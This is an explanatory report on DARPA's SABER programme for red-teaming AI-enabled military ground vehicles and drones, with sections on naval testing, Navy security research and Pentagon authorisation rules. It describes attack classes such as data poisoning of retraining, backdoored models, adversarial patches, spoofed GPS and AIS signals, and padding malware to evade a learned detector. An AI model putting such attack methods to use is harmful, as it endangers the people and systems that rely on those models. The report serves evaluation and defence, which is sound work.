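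The vehicles arrive with a working system for retraining their models, and the red team can attack that system too. One bidder asked whether the vehicles' developers would definitely train on data that the red team had poisoned. DARPA replied that it would test poisoned data but didn't guarantee that the developers would train on it. This is realistic, since a real enemy can't be sure of it either. The exercises will also examine how easily defenders notice an attack.

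### A ground exercise and an air exercise

SABER has two nine-month exercises. In each one, the red team attacks the same type of vehicle for about a week in months one, three, six and nine. In the first month it uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline, and in the later attacks it adds the contractors' new tools.

In the first exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle drives across country to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed by interfering with its perception. Public documents don't name the vehicle. One bidder assumed that it came from RACER, DARPA's programme for driving off-road without GPS or a prepared route, and DARPA neither confirmed nor corrected this in its answer. The assumption is plausible because the call for proposals told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle, where Overland AI, one of the companies that grew out of RACER, began in a University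 of Washington laboratory.

If the test vehicle is a RACER vehicle, the red team faces a mature system. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), soldiers used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a mock battle in November 2025, and developers can retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. The software also becomes more cautious when it is uncertain about what lies ahead. Average speed is therefore a sensible measure for such a vehicle, because an attack that only makes the software less certain would still slow it down. But an average can hide rare, serious failures. A vehicle that drives into a ditch once in 20 runs, and scores zero for that run, loses 5% of its average speed, the same as a vehicle that is always 5% slower.

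The second exercise uses drones with rotors and measures how often they complete a reconnaissance or strike mission. Their developers are adding AI so that the drones can finish a mission after jamming cuts off the operator. The red team will therefore attack a feature that defends against electronic warfare.

Measuring a success rate precisely takes many flights. Suppose a drone completes 18 of 20 missions undisturbed and 12 of 20 under attack. The measured loss is 30 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 55 points. DARPA hasn't said how many flights it plans. If it divides a week of flying among four levels of access and several kinds of attack, each combination will get only a few flights, and small differences between them will be indistinguishable from chance. Average speed is easier to measure precisely, because each flight gives a number rather than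 just a success or failure.

According to Bastian, the hypothesis behind the exercises is that a red team with the latest techniques and tools will assess these vehicles more effectively than a team without them. The planned experiments can't cleanly test this, because by month nine the red team will have had eight months to get to know the vehicle and might have improved even with its old tools. A second team that first worked on the vehicle in month nine, using only the old tools, would help separate the effect of the new tools from that of familiarity, but DARPA's published plans don't include one.

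### Scoring the red team

DARPA combines the damage, time and cost of an attack into a measure of AI red team effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack, so a lower P means more damage. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. C includes the cost of computing power. The weights θ set the importance of each and, according to Bastian's slides, sum to 1. A team that achieves nothing after taking the longest time and spending the most money scores 1, and better results raise the score.

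The target is a score 10% above the baseline in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine. For example, suppose a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h, the baseline attack slows it to 16 km/h, time and cost are both 0.5, and all three weights are equal. Then P is 0.8, the denominator is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.6, and the score is 1.67. A 40% increase requires a score of 2.33. The team could reach that by slowing the vehicle to just under 6 km/h with time and cost unchanged, or by cutting time and cost from 0.5 to 0.24 each without slowing the vehicle any further.

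Both improvements matter to a commander, because a weaker attack that takes an hour to prepare may be more dangerous than a stronger one that takes a month. But they call for different responses, and the combined score can't show which occurred, so anyone who uses the results will need P, T and C separately.

The weights also need care, because with equal weights an attack that takes no time, costs nothing and has no effect scores 3, while one that stops the vehicle completely at the greatest time and cost scores 1.5. Giving P more than half of the total weight would reverse that order. DARPA plans to choose the weights separately for each exercise and to settle the scaling of time and cost after the baseline experiment, so it could still rule out such results.

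Bastian's slides define P differently for the drones, as the mission failure rate under attack divided by the success rate without an attack. Taken literally, this definition would give a more damaging attack a worse score, so the call for proposals presumably gives the intended definition. The slides also describe 1/ARTE as a proxy for security risk, although this value falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging.

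A rising score reflects the attackers' performance. If it goes up by 40% between June and February, the vehicle may be just as vulnerable as before, and the red team may have become better at finding its weaknesses. A low score is also ambiguous, because the vehicle could be robust or the team unskilled.

### Contracts and progress so far

Three companies are known to have won SABER contracts, worth about $12.6 million in total. Lockheed Martin won the largest, worth up to $4,699,075, for work in Cherry Hill, New Jersey, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026). BAE Systems received $3,888,370 for work in Merrimack, New Hampshire. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract on 4 May. Kitware is developing physical-world attacks and will take part in field tests, and Scientific Systems Company is contributing experience in autonomous systems.

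HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026), the record for BAE Systems, lists 51 bids, as does the record for Lockheed Martin. These records don't make clear which company is building the common toolkit. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) that more contracts might follow.

DARPA will reimburse BAE Systems' costs instead of paying a fixed price. According to the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), the research is too uncertain to estimate its costs accurately, and there is little or no past data on how much work it takes.

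DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems contracts began on 1 February 2026. If the rest of the schedule moved by the same three months, the dates would be as follows.

| Stage | Implied dates |
|---|---|
| Preparation | February–May 2026 |
| Ground exercise | June 2026–February 2027 |
| Air exercise | March–November 2027 |
| Final reports and handover | December 2027–January 2028 |

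The ground baseline would have taken place in June 2026, and the next two experiments in August and November. DARPA and the companies have not confirmed any of these dates, and there are no published results from either exercise.

The lack of published results is weak evidence of how the work is going, because participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance and contractors must get DARPA's approval before they publish anything. The government has good reason for caution, since an accurate account of how to slow its vehicles would help an enemy do it. But secrecy also means outside researchers may never learn how well their laboratory attacks worked in the field, and other navies can't check whether the results would apply to their own vessels.

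SABER's red team will share feedback with the vehicles' developers, but the programme won't itself make the vehicles safer. DARPA told bidders that it wasn't interested in funding defences. However, Kitware's announcement also mentions techniques to protect against attacks, which is hard to reconcile with DARPA's answer. The programme page describes the targets as systems that could be in use within one to three years. The last drone results are due at the end of 2027, so some of the drones may already be in service when their developers receive the findings.

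### What a test at sea would need

DARPA's call covers ground vehicles and rotary-wing drones but not ships, and the sensors it lists don't include sonar. Bastian expects the methods to carry over to other battlefield systems because the two types of vehicle differ in the conditions that affect attacks. The table gives his comparison. Its final column, for an uncrewed vessel, is an extrapolation and not part of DARPA's plan.

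| Condition | Ground exercise | Air exercise | Test at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | From the ground | From the air | Close to the water, on a rolling deck |
| Light | Natural light and the vehicle's own | Natural light only | Natural light with glare from the water |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar, vegetation index | Cameras, sometimes thermal | Cameras, thermal, GPS, radar, AIS; sonar under water |
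| Movement | Two dimensions, constrained | Three dimensions, free | Two dimensions, mostly free; three under water |
| Where attackers can act | Along predictable paths | From any direction | In channels and harbour mouths; much harder in open sea |

A boat's cameras and thermal sensors are similar enough to those of the two vehicles that some lessons should transfer. But sound travels differently underwater from place to place and season to season, so testers would have to repeat a sonar experiment at several sites and times of year before they could treat the result as typical.

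Speed would be a misleading measure for a patrol boat, because slowing down for an unfamiliar vessel is often correct. Testers could instead record how close the boat came to other vessels, or how many disguised vessels it mislabelled. For mine hunting, mission success could also mislead, because a vehicle that finishes its search on time and reports a clear lane looks successful even if a deception made it miss every mine. Testers have to lay practice mines in known positions and count how many the vehicle misses.

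Testers can easily mistake the effects of weather for those of an attack. A boat's camera might find 90% of vessels in calm water and 72% in rough water. If the testers make their undisturbed runs on a calm day and their attack runs on a rough one, they will measure a P of 0.8 (72/90) even when the attack does nothing. Alternating the two kinds of run within the same hour would largely solve this. Undisturbed runs also show how often the boat fails without an attack, which matters for vessels as new as the two that collided off California in 2025.

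Encounters at sea take longer to stage than runs across a field. If testers staged ten a day for a week, they would have 70. Testing four levels of access, each with and without an attack, would leave fewer than nine encounters per case. A navy would need to run longer experiments or test fewer cases.

A counterfeit GPS or AIS signal meant for the test boat could mislead a passing ferry, so testers would need closed waters and permission to transmit. Feeding the false signals directly into the boat's receivers would protect bystanders, but testers would then again control the inputs, which SABER was designed to avoid.

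A naval exercise should probably also give one red team a captured boat to study for several months, since a fleet in contested waters is likely to lose one eventually. Another team could plant objects to try to influence retraining. A navy that updates its models every six days would release about 15 updates between the experiments in months three and six, which is enough time to see whether the objects have any effect.

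Tests of naval boats would also need to treat the human supervisor differently. DARPA will judge the red team partly by how it affects the decisions of a person who oversees the vehicle and can step in, but a boat that keeps radio silence has no such person for long periods. DARPA also told bidders to assume that the vehicles operate independently, though it might experiment with groups. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms, where an attack that makes one boat report a false contact might affect all the boats that receive the report.

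SABER covers only discriminative models, which interpret data, for example by labelling objects in a picture. It excludes generative models, which produce text or images. This scope suits the perception tasks on most uncrewed vehicles today, but the results won't apply to a vessel that uses a language model to plan its route or interpret orders. Bastian said in his SIGNAL Media interview that industry was already testing generative models and wasn't working on how older kinds of machine learning fit into battlefield systems.

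### A branch of cyber red teaming, or a separate field

SABER puts hackers and machine-learning researchers on the same team. Specialists disagree about whether this should be the norm. Cyber red teams are authorised to break into computer systems to test their security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper written mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming.

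Sinha and colleagues' main reason for testing both the model and the software around it is that attackers use whichever weakness is easiest, wherever it lies. A team that tests only one isn't imitating a real enemy. Testing only the model would also miss two things they point out: components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and a secure system can contain insecure parts if the right controls surround them.

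A review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams found that none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system for weaknesses or agreeing the scope and rules with its owner beforehand. Published papers may not reflect what professional teams do, particularly in classified work, but the gap between the two groups of papers fits DARPA's complaint about research limited to the model.

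Cyber teams also have decades of experience, including formal rules for what a team may attack and procedures for reporting flaws without helping criminals. The Pentagon's cyber testing has six phases, from understanding the security requirements to a full mock attack. In Bastian's slides, AI security testing stops after the third phase, and the existing phases are less developed. Sinha and colleagues expect extending the existing system to be faster and cheaper than building another, and note that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud computing and networked household devices.

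According to Sinha and colleagues, people on the other side think AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for people who find them. They worry that treating AI as a branch of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

Technical differences support part of that case. A programmer can often fix a conventional flaw with a small change to the code. Researchers have studied deceptive images for more than a decade without finding a comparable fix, and it is often hard to work out why a model failed on a particular input. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity also has flaws nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors. Engineers manage such flaws by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder and adding other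 layers of protection.

The comparison with Spectre doesn't help a team decide what to measure, though it is fair. A cyber team that gets into a navigation computer has shown that the way in exists, and after a repair it can try the same route again. A painted pattern that fools a ship detector might work in 15% of encounters in bright sun and 3% under cloud. To report those rates accurately, the team needs many runs with the pattern, and runs without it for comparison. After the model is retrained, the team has to test new patterns as well as the old one, and check that the model hasn't become worse at detecting ordinary ships. Cyber teams don't usually work this way, and a navy that simply added AI to their list of targets could easily get a report that a pattern "worked" without learning how often.

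Sinha and colleagues accept that cyber teams need new techniques, including repeated tests in varied conditions and searches for rare failures. They also propose recording each weakness that nobody can fully fix as a class, and each way of exploiting it as a separate entry. A navy would then list its detector's vulnerability to painted patterns as a standing weakness of every version, and the pattern that fools the current version as one example. Retraining might stop that pattern from working without removing the general vulnerability.

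The disagreement is therefore mostly about organisation. There is a strong case for a joint team for an uncrewed vessel, because an enemy can paint a hull, jam a link and break into a computer in the same operation. The joint team would still need separate methods for judging the model, and people who know how to design experiments. Separate reporting centres make more sense for a public chatbot, which may give its users harmful advice, than for a ship detector, whose failures have much the same consequences as a break-in.

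## Navy research funding and the rules for approving military AI

SABER doesn't test ships, but the US Navy funds its own security research. The programme described below mainly covers ordinary computer security. The Pentagon must approve any defence that comes out of such research before a crew can use it, and the approval process is hard to apply to a model that changes every few days.

### Old software, poor links and no expert aboard

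The *Applied Cyber Resiliency* page of the Office of Naval Research (ONR) describes a programme to toughen naval data and software so that a mission can continue during a cyber attack. Navies keep equipment for a long time, and ONR says they commonly run old programs whose source code is no longer available. It also worries about suppliers whose hardware and software it can't inspect, low-bandwidth links, and crews with little or no access to a cyber specialist. It therefore wants highly automated defences that address the root causes of weaknesses instead of recognising particular attacks.

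A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that computers run, which is very hard to read. Without the source code, engineers can't just correct a line and compile the program again. ONR funds tools that work out what a program does from its machine code, and tools that rewrite the machine code directly. A rewriting tool could remove functions a ship never uses, or give every ship a differently arranged copy of the same program, which is known as diversification. Suppose an attack works only if it jumps to one particular instruction, and the tool puts that instruction at random in one of 65,536 places. A single attempt then has a 1 in 65,536 chance of working, even if the enemy has perfected the attack on a captured copy.

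Diversification doesn't work well for learned models. Engineers could rearrange a network's neurons so that every boat has a different model file, but the models would still produce the same outputs, so a painted hull that fooled one would fool all of them.

ONR's description of the programme doesn't mention machine learning, but some of the programme's aims could help protect a boat that relies on a learned model. One aim is to stop attackers from using a weakness to put the whole system in an unsafe state. For example, control software could prevent the boat from steering within 200 metres of any radar contact, however the camera's model labels it. Another aim is to analyse components from any supplier and disrupt unwanted behaviour, which could include searching a delivered model for a backdoor, as IARPA's TrojAI programme tried to do. ONR also lists tools for securing "emerging technology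 systems", a term broad enough to cover almost any new technology. The remaining aims concern general computer security, which protects the software around a model but doesn't prevent the model itself from making errors.

ONR does not give the programme's budget or award sizes. ONR has funded at least one project directly about deceiving learned models, the Naval Postgraduate School's simulation of a submarine hiding from an acoustic detector. The Naval Air Systems Command, rather than ONR, issued the Navy's calls for work on cognitive sensors.

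### HACKtheMACHINE's "dangerous data"

ONR also helped recruit contestants for a public technology contest, which the Navy announced while setting up a task force for uncrewed systems. The flyer, the U.S. Navy's *HACKtheMACHINE Unmanned*, invited data scientists to find ways to "sort good data from dangerous data in degraded environments". In the detailed description, the dangerous data is malicious code rather than poisoned training data. The Navy supplied thousands of harmless and malicious code samples. Contestants had to adapt existing detectors, which needed many processors in a data centre, to run on a few racks of equipment aboard a vessel with no link to the cloud.

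Malicious code is easier to define than other kinds of dangerous data because an analyst can establish what a program does and label it accordingly. A sonar image of a planted drum contains nothing malicious, so a good solution to the Navy's challenge would not protect a mine-hunting model that retrains on staged scenes. It would also put another learned model on the boat that an enemy could deceive, for example by padding a malicious program with harmless code until the model gives it a lower score.

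In another part of the contest, the Navy offered cash prizes for finding flaws in the autopilots of surface, underwater and flying drones. It wanted to know whether someone who hacked one autopilot in a swarm could reach the other vehicles, crewed ships or the command network. The flyer doesn't list the prize amounts.

### Universities and allies

Universities also do research with the Navy's warfare centres, the laboratories that develop and test its equipment. The Naval Sea Systems Command pays for some of these projects through its Naval Engineering Education Consortium, partly to attract students to Navy jobs.

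Britain has put public money more directly into the security of machine-learning models. In November 2024 its government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research, with £8.22 million of initial funding and the defence ministry's research laboratory among its partners. The new laboratory covers national security in general rather than ships in particular. NATO's programme for start-ups, DIANA, has offered companies €100,000 in a first phase and up to €300,000 in a second, for work on a wide range of technologies. These sums are hard to compare with American spending because ONR doesn't give a figure for its programme.

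### How a system gets permission to operate

A US military computer system needs an authorisation to operate before anyone can use it for real work. Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 8510.01 sets out the procedure for getting one, called the Risk Management Framework. The department's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) confirms that AI systems have to go through the same procedure.

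The owner of a ship detector for a naval harbour, for example, first decides how much harm would follow if the system leaked information, gave altered information or stopped working. For this detector, altered labels would probably do the most harm. The owner then picks security controls from a standard catalogue, such as those for who can log in, what the system records about its users and how it checks updates. Owners may tailor the list but must record each deviation in a security plan.

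Engineers put the controls in place, and assessors check whether they work. An authorising official then reads the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official can refuse approval or approve the system with a list of faults that the owner must track and close. After approval, the owner must review the controls every year and eventually apply again.

An authorisation typically lasts up to three years. A programme like AMMO, with one update every six days, would release about 180 models in that time. Repeating the full procedure for each would make rapid retraining impossible. But if nobody reviews the system again until the authorisation expires, the official will have approved only the first model, which the vehicle stopped using within a week.

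For ordinary software, the Pentagon uses continuous authorisation. An official approves a team's way of building, testing and monitoring its software, and versions that pass the agreed checks don't need a new decision. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lists the criteria among its resources on authorisation. In September 2025 the Pentagon went further and announced a risk-management scheme based on automation and constant monitoring. Katie Arrington, the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, called the scheme "a cultural shift" in the announcement.

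### The 2025 guide for AI

The tailoring guide, dated 14 July 2025, explains how to apply this procedure to AI. For each stage of a system's life, from design to disposal, it identifies known threats and recommends controls from the standard catalogue to counter them. It relies heavily on ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of attacks on AI systems, for the threats. The guide notes that AI systems may change constantly as developers add training data, and it recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least every time the system comes up for a new authorisation.

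The guide's recommendations are advisory, so parts of the Pentagon can choose which ones suit them, and systems already in use don't have to adopt them. The guide also repeats binding requirements from elsewhere, including that every system be assessed and authorised. Owners can tailor their controls, but they can't skip steps or accept unmanageable risks.

A model can also inherit security controls from the computers it runs on. If an approved cloud service already controls who can log in, the model's developers don't have to build that control again. This saves a lot of work, but a secure server doesn't stop an enemy from painting a hull or staging a seabed to fool the model. An official who sees a long list of inherited controls could easily think the model is better protected than it is. The guide doesn't set performance standards either, so the official has to look elsewhere to find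 out how often a detector should be right, both in normal use and under attack.

### What Congress required for fiscal 2026

Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Two of its sections are mainly about the security of AI.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must set standards for testing and monitoring and cover threats such as model extraction, tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious model files that run code when someone opens them. A separate report on how well the Pentagon's existing practices work was due to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026.

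The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, including the weights, training data and evaluation software, and then to change its procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. The framework must deal with poisoned data, theft, tampering and dishonest insiders. (The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists poisoned data and counterfeit parts under section 1512, but in the text of the act they are in 1513.) A progress report was due on 16 June 2026, but section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the rule change. Until the procurement rules change, the section places no duties on contractors, such as a company that builds ship detectors.

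Neither section mentions evasion attacks. The list of threats in section 1512 isn't exhaustive, and the section's requirement for resilience against "unauthorized manipulation" could cover a hull painted to fool a detector. But a contractor could meet most of Congress's explicit requirements by encrypting its model weights, vetting its staff and signing its files, without testing its detector against adversarial patches.

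Section 1513 also directs the Pentagon to prioritize the most capable AI systems. That makes sense for the models that foreign hackers most want to steal. A small detector on a patrol boat is much less capable than a large language model in a data centre but much easier to capture. The framework must also match protection to the harm that theft or tampering could cause, which allows the Pentagon to protect the detector as well.

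Section 1533 of the act sets up a team to write standards for assessing AI models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the section requires assessments only for systems with at least 500 users a year. A detector used on 30 boats with ten operators each would have 300 users and fall below this threshold, however serious its mistakes might be.

| Rule | Who has to do what | Deadline |
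|---|---|---|
| DoD Instruction 8510.01 | Owners must get every system assessed and authorised | Already in force |
| 2025 tailoring guide | Advice on applying the instruction to AI | None |
| Section 1512 | Pentagon must adopt an AI security policy and report on its practices | 16 June and 31 August 2026 |
| Section 1513 | Pentagon must write a framework and make contractors follow it | Progress report by 16 June 2026; none for the rest |
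| Section 1533 | Pentagon must write assessment standards and apply them to major systems | 1 June 2027 and 1 January 2028 |

The dates in 2026 have passed. The two sections don't require the Pentagon to publish the policy or the reports, so outsiders may not be able to tell how fully it complied.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the act also bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing unless it first gives Congress a specified certification. Another section sets mandatory timelines for authorising officials, but only for cloud-hosted systems. That section could speed up approval of the platform on which developers retrain a mine-hunting model without affecting approval of the software on the vehicle.

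### The fiscal 2027 act in December 2026

Congress had not passed the next act by 3 December 2026. The House had approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A Senate committee approved another version, but Democrats' objections to the level of defence spending and the conflict with Iran kept it from a full Senate vote, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Staff from both chambers had been negotiating a common text since September. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Senate leaders might combine the act with a stopgap bill to keep the government open after 11 December.

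The House committee's bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk. The programme could help investigators connect similar failures, such as two vessels in different fleets misreading the same kind of trawler. The bill would also create a "rapid deployment framework" to speed up the approval of AI models on the Pentagon's enterprise platforms. A House Armed Services Committee draft lists this framework as section 1512, so "section 1512" refers to quite different rules in the two years. Neither proposal will become law unless it survives the negotiations.

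### The Army's memo on its battlefield network

An Army official's memo of 5 September 2025 shows what an authorising official can find in a system built quickly. The system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), is software that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril led the prototype under a $99.6 million contract, with the software company Palantir among its partners, according to Army Times' *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*. Anduril said the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the contract, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported.

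Gabriele Chiulli, who wrote the memo, was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer and the authorising official for the prototype. Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes Chiulli as finding "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Chiulli also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. According to The Sunday Guardian, Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as very high risk because an enemy might gain "persistent undetectable access".

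Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a digest of the press coverage, lists three main faults. The first was poor access control, which let any authorised user reach all the data. An intruder who stole one soldier's login could therefore have reached everything, when normally they would get only the data that soldier needs for the job.

The prototype also didn't log users' actions, so the Army would have had trouble finding out whether anyone had misused that access. The same gap would be serious in a system that stores training data, because investigators couldn't tell who had changed a label or when.

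Several applications from other companies contained high-severity vulnerabilities. An intruder who takes over one of them can try to reach the rest of the platform through it, and missing logs make that harder to notice.

All three are ordinary security faults that could also occur in a payroll system, but an intruder with this kind of access could steal a model or alter its answers without knowing anything about machine learning.

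The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the service had worked with the developer to prioritise and mitigate the faults (Collins, 2025). He also said that most problems took days or weeks to resolve and that one application still needed work, according to Particle.news. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform".

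These replies are compatible with the memo, because Chiulli was describing the prototype as it stood in early September and judged the whole platform together with the applications on it. Palantir's part could have been sound even if the combined system was not. The quick repairs suggest that the faults were not deeply built into the design, but also that the developers could have fixed many of them before the Army's review. The assurances come from the Army and the companies that built the system, so they are weaker evidence than a second assessment by Chiulli's office would be.

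The Army then expanded the project. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer as part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that by August NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, and the Army had asked for $4 billion for fiscal 2027. Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. In one recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated the application while people investigated.

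Isolating an application makes sense when soldiers have another way to do the job, and some at the exercise kept whiteboard maps as a backup. An uncrewed boat that isolates its only ship detector may have to sail without a way to recognise other vessels. Its designers would need a simpler backup, such as avoiding everything the radar detects.

### Faster approval or more testing

People who want faster approval argue that delay is itself a danger. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that the biggest risk to national defence "is not moving too fast. It's not moving fast enough", and that the side that can find and strike a target fastest wins. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI in a January 2026 strategy memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik et al.).

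They also argue that checks at the end of development are a poor way to make software secure. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested NGC2, told Axios that taking the finished system apart for security scans "would take forever". His commanders had asked for a simpler login because soldiers had to type long passwords repeatedly in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. Supporters of continuous scanning expect it to find new flaws sooner than preparing a large file for an official every three years. A similar argument supports AMMO's quick updates.

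People who want more testing reply that a rushed system can give an enemy unnoticed access, which was Chiulli's main concern. Tech Policy Press cites warnings from AI and safety engineers that commercial AI gives adversaries more weaknesses to exploit in military systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, says security requirements give suppliers a commercial reason to design for security from the start. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 Congress was considering withholding half of NGC2's development money until it had proof that the system worked.

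Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks, but lets it decide how to balance them. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favour speed because of Hegseth's memo, and want Congress to check that it takes risks such as tampering seriously. According to Lawfare, there is more agreement on security than on other AI safeguards, because Hegseth also wrote that the military should use AI "securely".

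A hypothetical example shows why both sides have a point. Suppose a new system has 200 serious flaws and testers find half of the remaining ones every two weeks. After eight weeks, they have found about 94% of the flaws, and about 12 remain. Another four weeks would find only about nine more, which seems a small gain if soldiers need the system now. But an enemy may need only one flaw, and the extra testing would leave about three instead of 12.

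Fast approval is fairly easy to justify for ordinary software, because automated scans can check a patch within hours and engineers can often fix flaws they find later. It is much harder to justify for retrained models, because no automated scan can reliably find a backdoor in a model's weights or recognise staged training data. An authorising official could therefore let security patches through automatically but require a person to examine the new training data before a retrained model goes to sea.
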